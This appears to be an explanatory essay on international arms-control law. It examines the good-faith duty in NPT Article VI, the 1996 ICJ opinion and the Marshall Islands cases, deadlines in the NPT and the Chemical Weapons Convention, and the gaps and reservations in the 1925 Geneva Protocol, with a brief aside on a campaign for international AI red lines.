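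"Good faith" therefore has enough content for courts to apply it without a number or a deadline, but they have mostly done so in disputes between two or three states about one subject. In the Macedonian case, for example, the judges could compare successive proposals for a single name. Article VI involves about 190 parties and an open-ended set of measures, so a state accused of refusing one negotiation can usually point to another in which it took part.

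Sagan adds a comparison from American contract law. An authoritative summary of that law lists types of bad faith that courts have recognized, such as "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" and "lack of diligence and slacking off". Another test in the summary is whether a party's conduct is consistent with the other side's justified expectations. Diplomats would recognize the evasions these principles describe, although the principles do not bind states in their treaty relations.

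### The 1996 advisory opinion

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer (United Nations, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1996). They found no treaty or customary rule that specifically outlawed nuclear weapons everywhere (International Court of Justice, 1996). Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The judges saw signs that such a customary rule might be emerging, but many states still relied on nuclear deterrence.

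The Court then turned to Article VI, which the General Assembly had not asked about. It said the article imposes "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament, through negotiations in good faith. In the Court's reading, states had a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". All fourteen judges voted for the final paragraph, which declared that states must bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament "to a conclusion".

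That paragraph does not mention the NPT, and some lawyers have concluded that the duty also binds states outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan. The Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, wrote in a separate declaration that the twofold duty had become part of customary law. Hayashi points out that other lawyers do not think the opinion goes that far.

### Ford's objections and the replies to them

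Ford argues that the Court was wrong and that Article VI is purely an obligation of conduct. He first questions the opinion's authority, since advisory opinions do not bind states. Nobody had asked the Court about Article VI, so one of its judges, Stephen Schwebel, called its comments a "dictum", a remark outside the question to be decided. Ford suggests that the Court may have exceeded its powers. The unanimous vote makes the passage harder to dismiss, but the judges decided the point without full argument from governments.

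His argument from the text is stronger. The drafters wrote clear commands elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have explicitly required states to conclude disarmament negotiations if they had wanted to. The preamble also refers to the parties' "intention" to achieve an end to the arms race, and to easing international tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament. Evans, who is much less sympathetic to the American record, agrees that the Court stretched the ordinary meaning of the words.

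Ford also asks how anyone could apply the Court's reading to a single state. Negotiations succeed only if several governments agree. Suppose a disarmament treaty needs all five recognised nuclear powers, and each of four has an 80 percent chance of accepting fair terms, independently of the others. Even if the fifth did everything right, there would be no treaty about 59 percent of the time. It would be strange to call that government a violator because others refused.

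One can defend the Court by treating the duty to conclude negotiations as collective. If the nuclear powers never disarmed, they would breach it together, even if nobody could say which of them was to blame. Ford allows that the parties might arguably be in collective breach. But a collective breach does little to help enforcement, because other states need to know whom to hold responsible.

Evans takes a position between Ford and the Court. On this view, states must pursue negotiations sincerely, diligently and consistently, with the aim of achieving nuclear disarmament, but they have no legal duty to achieve it. The three readings agree about more cases than the argument might suggest:

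| Conduct | The Court in 1996 | Evans | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state refuses all disarmament talks | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A state attends talks only for show | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A state negotiates seriously, but others refuse to agree | Duty still unfulfilled | Compliance | Compliance |

Most accusations are about whether a state is negotiating seriously or only for show, so lawyers would still disagree about them even if they settled the argument about the 1996 opinion. Ford calls the meaning of Article VI "precise", but also writes that judging a country's seriousness is a "necessarily subjective task". He declines to list criteria for compliance and would leave the judgement to a reasonable observer. On Ford's reading, Article VI is precise about the kind of duty it imposes but vague about how much effort satisfies it.

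Ford acknowledges another awkward result of his reading. A state that sought negotiations in good faith while its arms race grew worse would comply with Article VI, but a state that ended the race unilaterally, without pursuing negotiations, technically might not. He answers that ending the race would leave the state nothing to negotiate about. This is sensible, but it goes beyond the literal text he otherwise relies on.

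Ford considers the American record excellent. He cites estimates that the US arsenal peaked at 32,500 warheads in 1967, and by Scheinman's account it had fallen to roughly 10,000 by 2005. Critics reply that a government may retire old weapons because it no longer needs them and still plan to keep the rest indefinitely. If Article VI imposes a duty of conduct, a decline in warheads is only indirect evidence of compliance. It shows that a government has been willing to reduce its arsenal, but not that it has been negotiating towards eliminating it.

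Sagan accuses the George W. Bush administration of bad faith on narrower grounds. He accepts Ford's point that the disarmament steps adopted at the 2000 review conference were not legally binding. But the administration refused even to discuss them at the next conference, in 2005, and would not ask the Senate to reconsider the CTBT. In Sagan's view, this disappointed other parties' justified expectations and evaded the spirit of the bargain, although he does not accuse individual diplomats of bad faith. His objection to the refusal to discuss the steps is fairly strong, because a government that has changed its mind can still explain why and offer alternatives. His objection about the CTBT is weaker, because Article VI does not require any particular measure.

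### Duties of states without nuclear weapons

Sagan points out that Article VI binds all parties to the treaty, although diplomats usually discuss it as a promise that the nuclear powers made to everyone else. Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. If many countries build such plants, the nuclear powers will be less willing to disarm, because any of those countries could quickly build nuclear weapons. Sagan therefore argues that non-nuclear states must negotiate in good faith about international control of these plants.

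Many non-nuclear governments resist such controls by citing Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Sagan replies that the right applies only to states that comply with the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. This answers a state that violates the ban, but it doesn't show that a compliant state must accept new limits. Sagan himself reads Article VI as requiring a compliant state to discuss new limits seriously, while leaving it free to refuse them.

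Ford extends the argument to general disarmament. Hardly any government is negotiating a treaty to abolish conventional forces, so most parties would be in breach if critics held them to the same standard as the United States. He concludes that states should either censure the whole international community or treat Article VI as more of an aspiration. But good faith plausibly requires more of a state with thousands of warheads than of a state with none, because the former can offer far more in disarmament talks.

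### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, asked the Court to enforce Article VI. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, as the law firm Fietta recounts in *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. It claimed that they had failed to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. It also accused Britain of modernizing its nuclear forces and opposing other countries' efforts to start talks. The claims against India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea relied on customary law because those states were outside the NPT or claimed to have left it.

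Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six states did not consent, so the Court could not hear the claims against them.

Britain objected that it had no legal dispute with the Marshall Islands when the case began. On 5 October 2016, in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the judges upheld this objection and did not consider the merits. They reached the same result in the cases against India and Pakistan. The votes were close:

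| Respondent | No dispute existed | Court cannot proceed to the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8–8, with the president's casting vote | 9–7 |
| India | 9–7 | 10–6 |
| Pakistan | 9–7 | 10–6 |

The majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a statement it made at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, which accused the states with nuclear arsenals of failing in their legal obligations. The majority found the statement too general because it did not say what Britain had done wrong. Britain had also not attended the conference.

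A dissent in the British case at the International Court of Justice argued that a dispute had begun to form before the application and that a dispute can crystallize during the proceedings. It also criticized the majority for not distinguishing the British case, which concerned a treaty duty, from the cases against India and Pakistan. In *The International Law Gaze*, the law scholar Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez accused the Court of having "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The majority's test looks formalistic, since the Marshall Islands could have met it by sending Britain a specific complaint before suing.

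The Court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds, not because "good faith" was too vague to apply. Even if Article VI had required every nuclear power to dismantle its last warhead by the end of 1999, the Court could not have heard the claims against the six states that had not accepted its jurisdiction. Britain could still have argued that the Marshall Islands had never complained to it directly. A missed deadline might have helped to show that Britain knew of the disagreement, and because the judges split eight to eight, one changed vote could have changed the result.

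If the judges had reached the merits, the vagueness of the obligation would have mattered, because they would have had to decide which negotiations Britain should have pursued and how much flexibility it should have shown. The 2011 judgment suggests that they could have decided this, though it would have been harder than in a dispute about a country's name.

Another obstacle was that a duty to negotiate involves other states. Under the Monetary Gold principle, named after a 1954 case, the Court will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of an absent state. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* agrees that there was no dispute but argues that the Court should also have decided other objections, including this one. To judge whether Britain caused talks to fail, the Court might have had to assess the United States and Russia too. Even a vaguely worded duty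 to dismantle one's own weapons would raise this problem less, because each state could perform it alone.

The Marshall Islands could have sent Britain a formal complaint and sued again. But in February 2017, Britain changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consented. This makes a second case against Britain very unlikely.

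### A boycott and a disputed initiative

In 2016 the UN General Assembly decided to open negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, citing Article VI among other reasons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the 1996 opinion with helping to bring this about. States adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. The United States, Britain and France did not attend the negotiations and said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty.

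The three governments clearly refused to negotiate. They never entered the talks, so the question of whether they were flexible there does not arise. But to prove a breach, an accuser would also have to show that Article VI required them to join these particular talks. The governments argued that a ban which ignored the security reasons for nuclear deterrence would not eliminate a single weapon, which amounts to denying that it was an effective measure. Because Article VI leaves the choice of measures open, a state can probably decline one negotiation if it is seriously pursuing another. A government that rejected every proposal and made none of its own would be in breach even on Ford's reading.

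The American initiative called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament is a harder case. Ford, by then an assistant secretary of state, introduced it in 2018 under a slightly different name. The United States argued that poor security conditions were blocking disarmament and invited other governments to discuss how to improve them. It presented the initiative as evidence of its commitment to "effective measures" under Article VI. Evans reports that more than 40 states attended the first meeting in Washington, including the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Pakistan and Israel. They discussed states' incentives to acquire nuclear weapons, the role of international institutions, and ways to reduce nuclear risks in the meantime.

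Evans concludes that the initiative could be an effective measure but is less sure that the United States acted in good faith. The evidence for good faith is that participants described the discussions as open and that the United States let other governments' concerns influence the agenda. But some governments suspected that Washington was adding preconditions to a duty it already had. During the same period, the United States also left the INF Treaty, showed no clear interest in extending New START unless China joined, and requested $44.5 billion for its nuclear forces in a single year.

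The North Sea test requires a state to contemplate changing its own position, not just to attend talks and speak frankly. The United States could have shown that it was doing so by naming the conditions under which it would make further cuts, and then making the cuts when those conditions arose. General talks about the security environment did not commit it to anything so specific. But a government that sincerely believed tension was the main obstacle might well have started the same way. In 2021 a new administration extended New START without China's participation, which shows that security conditions had not ruled out every agreement. The extension only kept existing limits in place, however, so it does not show that the previous administration had been insincere about the obstacles to deeper cuts.

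## Obligations without a deadline

Suppose two states promise to destroy the same kind of weapon, one by 31 December 2030 and the other "at an early date". If both still have the weapon on 1 January 2031, the first has clearly broken its promise. The second may have too, but no particular day marks the start of its breach. On any day, it can argue that if the day before was early enough, one more day can hardly have made it too late.

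A state can breach a duty that has no deadline, because some delays are too long on any reading. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled on Senegal's failure to prosecute Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom victims accused of torture. The UN torture convention sets no time limit for sending such a case to prosecutors. The judges held that a state must do so within a reasonable time, and that Senegal had failed to, since twelve years had passed since the first complaint. The case was easier than one about Article VI of the NPT would be, because Senegal could have performed the duty by itself and the Court had jurisdiction.

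A deadline also concentrates the penalty for delay at a single date. Suppose a government saves 2 units for every year it postpones a burdensome step, and other states impose a penalty of 20 units as soon as it misses a fixed date. It should finish on time unless it can keep delaying for more than ten years afterwards. Without a date, suppose the same 20 units build up at 1 unit a year as other states lose patience. The government then saves 2 and loses 1 with each year of delay, so it always gains by waiting. The weakness of a deadline is that once a government has missed it and incurred the penalty, it gives the government no further reason to hurry.

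### What has to happen early

On its face, Article VI sets no time limit for disarmament, not even a vague one. The parties must pursue negotiations on effective measures relating to "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date ...". The phrase "at an early date" directly follows the arms race, and a second "to" then introduces disarmament as a separate subject. In the preamble, the parties similarly declare their intention to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date" and to take measures "in the direction of nuclear disarmament".

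Even for the arms race, "at an early date" describes only what the negotiations should aim at. In his Arms Control Today review, Wulf lists the phrase among the qualifications that make Article VI weaker than a clause requiring states to conclude agreements by a "date certain".

The duty of good faith gives a promise to disarm some force even without a deadline, because a government that put off talks forever would not be pursuing them. This partly answers the objection that such a promise would be empty unless the parties meant disarmament to come reasonably soon. But good faith governs how states negotiate and does not set a date for the result. The drafters also rejected proposals to list particular disarmament steps in the article, which makes it hard to argue that they silently agreed on a timetable.

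### Dates added in 1995 and 2000

Article X of the NPT did set one important date. Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Wulf recalls that Indonesia proposed rolling extensions of 25 years, while the United States campaigned to make the treaty permanent. Under Indonesia's plan, non-nuclear states could have asked at each renewal what the nuclear powers had done to earn another extension. But a threat to let the treaty lapse would have been hard to believe, because those states also relied on it for their own security. A West African official told the Americans that his country was not currently worried about its neighbors' nuclear ambitions but could not be sure about the next 25 years.

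When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in May 1995, they also adopted a set of principles and objectives that listed three disarmament tasks but indicated timing for only two. They called for a comprehensive test ban treaty "no later than 1996" and for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. They promised only "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

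Governments finished only the first task on time. India blocked the test ban text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so other governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The deadline probably helped by giving governments a reason not to delay. But negotiations had begun in January 1994, and governments readily accept a date they already expect to meet. The deadline also covered only the negotiations. The parties set no date for bringing the treaty into force, and it is still not in force.

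In 2000 the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as one of thirteen practical steps. This was closer to a promise of result than anything in Article VI, but it had no date. Another step called for negotiations on the fissile material ban "with a view to their conclusion within five years". By 2005 those negotiations had not started, and by 2026 they had not produced a treaty. No particular state could be blamed for missing the target, because the task belonged to a conference in which any member could prevent agreement. A deadline is therefore less useful for a collective duty than for one that a state can perform alone.

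### The 2010 drafts

The most direct attempt to give Article VI a timetable came at the 2010 review conference. Acheson (2010) reported on the drafting for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *Potential approaches toward building consensus for looking at a framework for consideration*. An early text from the committee's chair recognized a need to implement Article VI "within a timebound framework". Most of the delegations that spoke supported the idea, but the French ambassador asked the committee to delete the sentence, and the United States and Russia also opposed deadlines.

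The chair of the group drafting the action plan then issued a revised version with nearly all the dates removed. The conference changed the text again before adopting it on 28 May.

| Subject | First draft | Revised draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations among the nuclear powers | "not later than 2011" | "timely" | "promptly" |
| Nuclear powers' report to the other parties | 2012 | During the next review cycle | 2014 |
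| Plan for eliminating nuclear weapons | A conference in 2014 to consider a roadmap to elimination "within a specified timeframe" | A meeting to agree on a roadmap, with no date for the meeting or for elimination | No meeting or roadmap; the 2015 review conference would "take stock" |

The first revision dropped the words "within a specified timeframe" but kept the goal of complete elimination. The verbs also became weaker. According to Acheson, states that would have had to conclude, negotiate or adopt something now had only to pursue, discuss or consider it. Elsewhere in the final document, the conference recorded that a majority of parties wanted "specified timelines" for the last phase of disarmament, but this committed nobody. The only date restored was for a report, and all five nuclear powers submitted reports in 2014.

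France's ambassador opposed a timeline, saying that "artificial deadlines" had never worked in nuclear disarmament and that setting deadlines and missing them would weaken the treaty. Algeria's delegation replied that a timeline is a tool for measuring progress and that Article VI lacks one. Canada looked for wording between a strict timetable and no timetable at all.

Acheson accuses the nuclear powers of a double standard, because the NPT sets deadlines for everyone else. Under Article III, a non-nuclear state's inspection agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but did not bring its agreement into force until April 1992, almost five years late. In 2010, about twenty parties, most of them with little or no nuclear material, still had no agreement in force. The deadline let the inspectors publish a list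 of the late states, although it did not make those states comply. Article VI sets no deadline, so no one can make such a list for it.

### Three conferences without an agreed text

The parties have not agreed on a substantive final document since 2010. The United Nations records that they failed to agree at the 2015 and 2022 conferences "despite intensive consultations", and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May, also without agreement.

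| Conference | Immediate obstacle | Disarmament timing in the last draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No date for elimination |
| 2022 | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant | Talks on a successor to New START before it expired in 2026; no date for elimination |
| 2026 | A sentence about Iran | No dates for disarmament |

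A missed date contributed to the failure of the 2015 NPT Review Conference. In 2010, the parties had agreed that a conference on the Middle East zone should meet in 2012, but it did not. The 2015 draft set a new date, 1 March 2016, which the United States objected to as arbitrary. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the 2015 failure to the United States' rejection of the proposal for this conference. The episode supports France's second argument, since the grievance over the missed 2012 date helped prevent agreement on everything else.

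The 2022 draft came closest to a dated disarmament commitment. The European Leadership Network's *Stop the bleeding* (2024) quotes a passage that would have committed Russia and the United States to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on a successor framework to New START before the treaty expired. If the parties had adopted this dated obligation of conduct, they could have asked on 5 February 2026 whether serious talks had taken place, though they would still have had to argue about whether the talks were in good faith. Russia blocked the whole document over the power plant, so neither government had made the commitment when New START expired without a successor. The nuclear powers had also resisted broader benchmarks and timelines, although they seemed willing to report twice in each review cycle.

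By 2026 the proposals were weaker. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that, between the first draft and the last, negotiators removed or weakened references to the urgency of nuclear disarmament, to a successor to New START, and to the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not allow states to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove wording that would have committed them to specific actions, while accusing one another of endangering disarmament.

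The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" and noted that this "could facilitate future arms control discussions". That is less than Article VI, which has required states to pursue negotiations since 1970. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* criticizes the draft for containing no "specific or time-bound commitments" on disarmament. Earlier drafts also required the nuclear powers to present reports in every review cycle, but the last draft required them only for the next cycle and dropped the requirement for an interactive discussion (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

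None of the three conferences failed directly over disarmament timing. In 2026 the American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the last draft, and the main dispute was about the sentence on Iran. The conference president never put the text to a decision. But Elbahtimy reports that many of the NPT's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the weakened draft. Governments had little reason to make concessions for a text with so few benefits for them.

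The older commitments remain in place. In a working paper for the 2026 conference, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (2026), a group of non-nuclear states, said that past commitments were still valid and that progress on disarmament was inadequate. Under the conference agenda, delegates were also to take the outcomes of 1995, 2000 and 2010 into account (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). One advantage of leaving the "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 undated is that no government can claim it has expired, whereas a five-year target looks obsolete after ten years.

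### Deadlines for destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention set exact deadlines for disarmament. When it entered into force on 29 April 1997, its original members had ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. They also had to destroy 1 percent of the most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 percent within five and 45 percent within seven, so other members could notice a delay long before the final date. A state that needed more time could request an extension, but only up to 29 April 2012.

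Russia had declared about 40,000 tons of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Both needed extensions of intermediate deadlines, and in December 2006 the other members gave them until the last permitted day to finish. Russia was short of money and relied partly on foreign aid to build its destruction plants. In the United States, people living near depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed burning the weapons, so the government had to develop other methods. The convention also requires states to protect people and the environment during destruction, which limited how much either country could speed up the work.

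When the extended deadline arrived in 2012, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60 percent. Libya, where civil war had interrupted the work, was also late. Nobody disputed that the three states had missed the deadline. The United States had warned the other members in 2006 that it did not expect to meet it, so they had time to prepare a response.

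In December 2011, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, on how to treat states that would miss the April 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles. Those states had to finish "in the shortest time possible", set a planned completion date, report on their progress and accept visits to their destruction sites. The convention allows members to restrict a violator's rights and to refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, but the members did neither. They replaced an exact deadline with a vague phrase and relied on regular scrutiny to make it work. Russia finished on 27 September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years late.

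### Did the missed deadline do more than the undated promise?

Stockpiles shrank substantially under both kinds of promise. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and, according to the European Leadership Network, about 12,000 in 2024. That is a fall of more than 80 percent, even though Article VI contains no schedule. Other treaties and the end of the Cold War explain much of the decline. The declared Russian and American chemical weapons stockpiles fell to zero.

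The deadline for chemical weapons clearly made delay easier to discuss. Members could calculate how many tons remained and how late each state was, and a late state had to explain itself and produce a plan. The date also entered domestic politics in 2007, when the US Congress ordered the Defense Department to finish destroying its chemical weapons by the convention's deadline and in no case after 2017. The department missed both dates, but officials had to account to Congress as well as to other governments.

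The NPT sets no deadline for disarmament, so its parties cannot say how far behind schedule a nuclear power is. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after previously announcing a limit of 180. Critics said this went against its disarmament commitments. But Britain had set the 180 limit itself and could change it without missing any deadline agreed with other states.

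It is harder to show that the chemical deadline caused more disarmament. Congress had first ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the convention entered into force, and had set a 1994 deadline that the army also missed. The United States wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway, whereas all five recognised nuclear powers still rely on nuclear deterrence. The convention also required states to declare every stockpile and let inspectors watch the destruction. The deadline would have achieved much less without these measures, which would have had some effect on their own.

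The convention's history weakens France's claim that missed deadlines damage a treaty. No member left over the delays, and the late states finished destroying their weapons. The failed plan for a Middle East conference in 2012 did far more harm to the NPT. This is probably because Russia and the United States were visibly destroying their weapons when they missed their date, so other members could treat the delay as a practical problem. In the Middle East case, the governments concerned still disagreed about the terms on which they would meet at all. A missed date does little harm to a treaty when the late party is plainly trying to meet its obligation, but it can do serious damage when the delay shows that a government is refusing to go ahead.

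### A date for agreeing on AI red lines

Su Cizem, a policy analyst at the Future Society, describes the campaign for AI red lines in Into AI Safety's *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*. The campaign began around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and its public call asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. By early October 2026 they had not done so.

The date binds no government, and it applies to reaching an agreement rather than to any limit on AI systems. It also resembles the five-year target of 2000 in that missing it would show that governments were late, but not which of them was responsible. Delay may also do more harm than it did with chemical weapons. The Russian and American stockpiles were under guard and shrinking while the two countries overran their deadlines, whereas AI developers may cross a proposed red line while governments are still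 negotiating it.

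## The gaps in the 1925 Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 entered into force on 8 February 1928 and had 146 parties in April 2025 (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). It prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but does not stop states from making or storing them. Most owners of chemical weapons stockpiles held them lawfully until the Chemical Weapons Convention set deadlines for destroying them.

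### What is vague and what is missing

The text of the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is barely a page long. It forbids the parties to fight with "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" or "analogous liquids, materials or devices", and bans "bacteriological methods of warfare".

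An earlier, narrower ban had already failed. In 1899 governments at The Hague renounced "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969) describes how armies got around this in the First World War. At Ypres in 1915, the Germans released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. They also fired gas shells that contained shrapnel, and argued that spreading gas was therefore not the shells' "sole object". The French fired tear gas and said that it was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious. The 1925 wording removed the two German excuses because it covers these gases however an army delivers them, but it did not clearly rule out the French argument about tear gas.

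| Subject | Wording of the Protocol | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | "other gases" | None in practice |
| Tear gas | "other gases" in English, "similaires" in French | Ambiguity |
| Weedkillers sprayed on crops | "analogous liquids, materials or devices" | Vagueness |
| Microbes other than bacteria | "bacteriological methods" | Vagueness |
| Development, production and stockpiling | None | Gap |
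| Inspections and penalties | None | Gap |
| War against a state outside the treaty, or against rebels | Parties bound only "as between themselves" | Gap |

The gaps arose because the Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade, whose delegates had no mandate to negotiate disarmament. The United States proposed that the trade treaty ban exports of poison gas. Zanders recounts that many of the chemicals had ordinary industrial uses, and that an export ban would have prevented states without a chemical industry from buying a weapon their rivals could make at home. The military experts agreed almost unanimously that a ban on trade had little value without a ban on use. The delegates therefore dropped the export ban and put a ban on use in a separate document.

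The Protocol also has no inspection system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organization, explains that the Protocol is a rule of warfare, not an arms-control agreement. Soldiers and doctors can often recognise a gas attack without inspecting a factory, so a ban on use needs less verification than a ban on possession. But someone still has to investigate disputed attacks, and the Protocol gave nobody that task.

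### How reservations weakened the ban

The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders interprets this as a contract, which stops applying if one side breaks it. A party attacked with gas may retaliate with gas, and no party is bound toward a state that has not joined.

Many governments wrote these limits into reservations. France, which ratified first, declared in 1926 that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies broke the ban. The Soviet Union, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands followed with similar conditions about retaliation, though the Dutch one covered only chemical weapons.

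Bunn argues that the first part of the French declaration added nothing, because the Protocol already bound states only towards other parties. The part about allies changed the law. Normally only an injured state may suspend its duties, and only towards the state that injured it. Under the French reservation, if Japan had used gas against China while allied with Germany, France could have used gas against Germany, even if Germany had used none and there were no French victims.

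Bunn also points out that such a condition gives allies a reason to restrain one another, since a gas attack by one exposes all of them to retaliation. States that made no reservation probably gained the same freedom towards those that did. For example, Italy ratified two days before the Soviet Union and never objected to the Soviet condition. Bunn considers this silence acceptance, so Italy could have relied on the same condition in a war with the Soviet Union.

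Between parties, the Protocol was in effect close to a ban on first use. When the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson summarized it, he inserted the word "(first)" before "use" (Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*). The text did not prohibit even first use against states outside the treaty.

NTI's archived page *Geneva Protocol* lists 23 states that still hold reservations, including China, India, Israel, Syria and the United States. France, Russia, Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and several Commonwealth and East European countries have withdrawn theirs, so more than 28 states have made reservations in total. Most withdrawals followed the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which prohibit possession. A state that may not own gas cannot lawfully retaliate with it, so the remaining reservations now make little practical difference to members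 of those conventions.

### Tear gas

The English and French texts of the Protocol are equally authentic. The English phrase "other gases" could mean every gas used as a weapon, including tear gas. The French "similaires" ("similar") suggests only gases like the asphyxiating and poisonous ones. Even in English, lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind. But the phrase must cover more than the two named types, because no one doubts that the Protocol bans mustard gas, which experts advising the League of Nations in 1924 classed as an irritant, alongside tear gas.

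The drafting history goes back to the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which barred Germany from making such gases. An early English draft said "similar gases", which a drafting committee changed to "other gases" without any recorded discussion. Bunn infers that the committee intended no change in meaning and that tear gas probably remained lawful. He adds that the League's experts had described how police used tear gas to make arrests without killing anyone. If the 1925 delegates had wanted to ban it in war, he would have expected at least one of them to say so.

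Buergenthal (1970), in *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same record. The early Versailles draft also covered any liquid, any material and "any similar device capable of use in war", so it used "similar" broadly. In French usage, "toxiques" can include irritants such as tear gas, a reading that would bring tear gas within the ban whatever "similaires" means. The Protocol took its wording from a 1922 treaty. The American advisers whose views led to that treaty had wanted to ban gases "whether toxic or nontoxic", but the American delegation did not put that phrase to the conference. The record does not show that the drafters ever decided the question.

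Governments tried soon afterwards to settle whether the Protocol covered tear gas. *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period Regarding the Prohibition* (1969) describes a British memorandum of November 1930, which stated that the Protocol prohibited tear gas in war and asked whether others agreed. Eleven governments did, including France, the Soviet Union, Italy and Japan. The American delegate wanted further study and argued that governments would hesitate to renounce the wartime use of a weapon they used on their own people. About half of the 27 governments taking part said nothing.

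By January 1933 the American position had changed. The US representative at the League's disarmament conference said there was "no question" of using tear gas in war, and asked only to keep it for the police. Delegates accepted a draft article that banned tear gas by name, but the conference collapsed. These exchanges show what many governments wanted from a new treaty, but they are weaker evidence about the 1925 Protocol, since the commission had said in its report on the 1930 exchange that it could not give a definite opinion.

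The question of which agents the Protocol covers returned during the Vietnam War. On 24 March 1965, the American government first acknowledged using chemical agents in Vietnam, according to *Chemical Warfare in Vietnam* (2009). American officials argued that the Protocol did not cover agents that governments "commonly use to control riots by their own people". More than 50 countries used the tear gases CN and CS for riot control, and Bunn considers the test "reasonably precise". The test identifies the permitted substances fairly well, but it does not limit how an army uses them.

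The government had described tear gas as a humane way to deal with enemy fighters who hid among civilians. Bunn cites reports that helicopters dropped many tear gas grenades on enemy positions before B-52s bombed them, apparently to drive people out of tunnels so that the bombs would kill them. American forces also used adamsite, which causes vomiting and was not a common police weapon, though they later appear to have stopped authorizing it. The riot-control test gave critics a clear objection to adamsite but not to the use of tear gas before bombing, because the tear gas, CS, was a riot-control agent however it was used.

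In 1930 Britain led the effort to ban all tear gas, but in 1970 it made an exception for CS. Its foreign secretary said CS was less toxic than the smoke screens Britain had always regarded as lawful. Buergenthal calls this distinction untenable, because experts had not considered the tear gases of the First World War harmful either.

### Herbicides, the 1969 vote and the American compromise

Chemical weedkillers suitable for warfare did not exist in 1925. The League's experts had reported the year before that they knew of no gas that seriously affected vegetation. Bunn infers that the drafters probably did not mean to ban chemical attacks on plants. Buergenthal thinks the report explains why nobody discussed such attacks but does not show that the drafters wanted to exclude them from the ban. The text bans all "analogous" materials without mentioning people, which supports reading it to cover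 plants. The ban on biological weapons covers plants more clearly, because the Polish delegate who proposed it warned specifically about attacks on fields and orchards.

The United States defended herbicides as it had defended tear gas, by pointing to their use at home against "weeds and other unwanted vegetation". The comparison fitted the early spraying of jungle along roads in Vietnam, which removed cover for ambushes, but not the later destruction of rice crops in enemy-held areas.

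On 16 December 1969 the UN General Assembly tried to end both disputes by declaring that the rules embodied in the Protocol prohibited any chemical agent used for its "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". Eighty states voted in favor, three (Australia, Portugal and the United States) voted against, and 36 abstained. Such resolutions do not bind states, and most NATO members abstained or voted against this one. The vote therefore showed which reading most governments preferred, but it did not amount to an agreement among the parties about what the Protocol meant.

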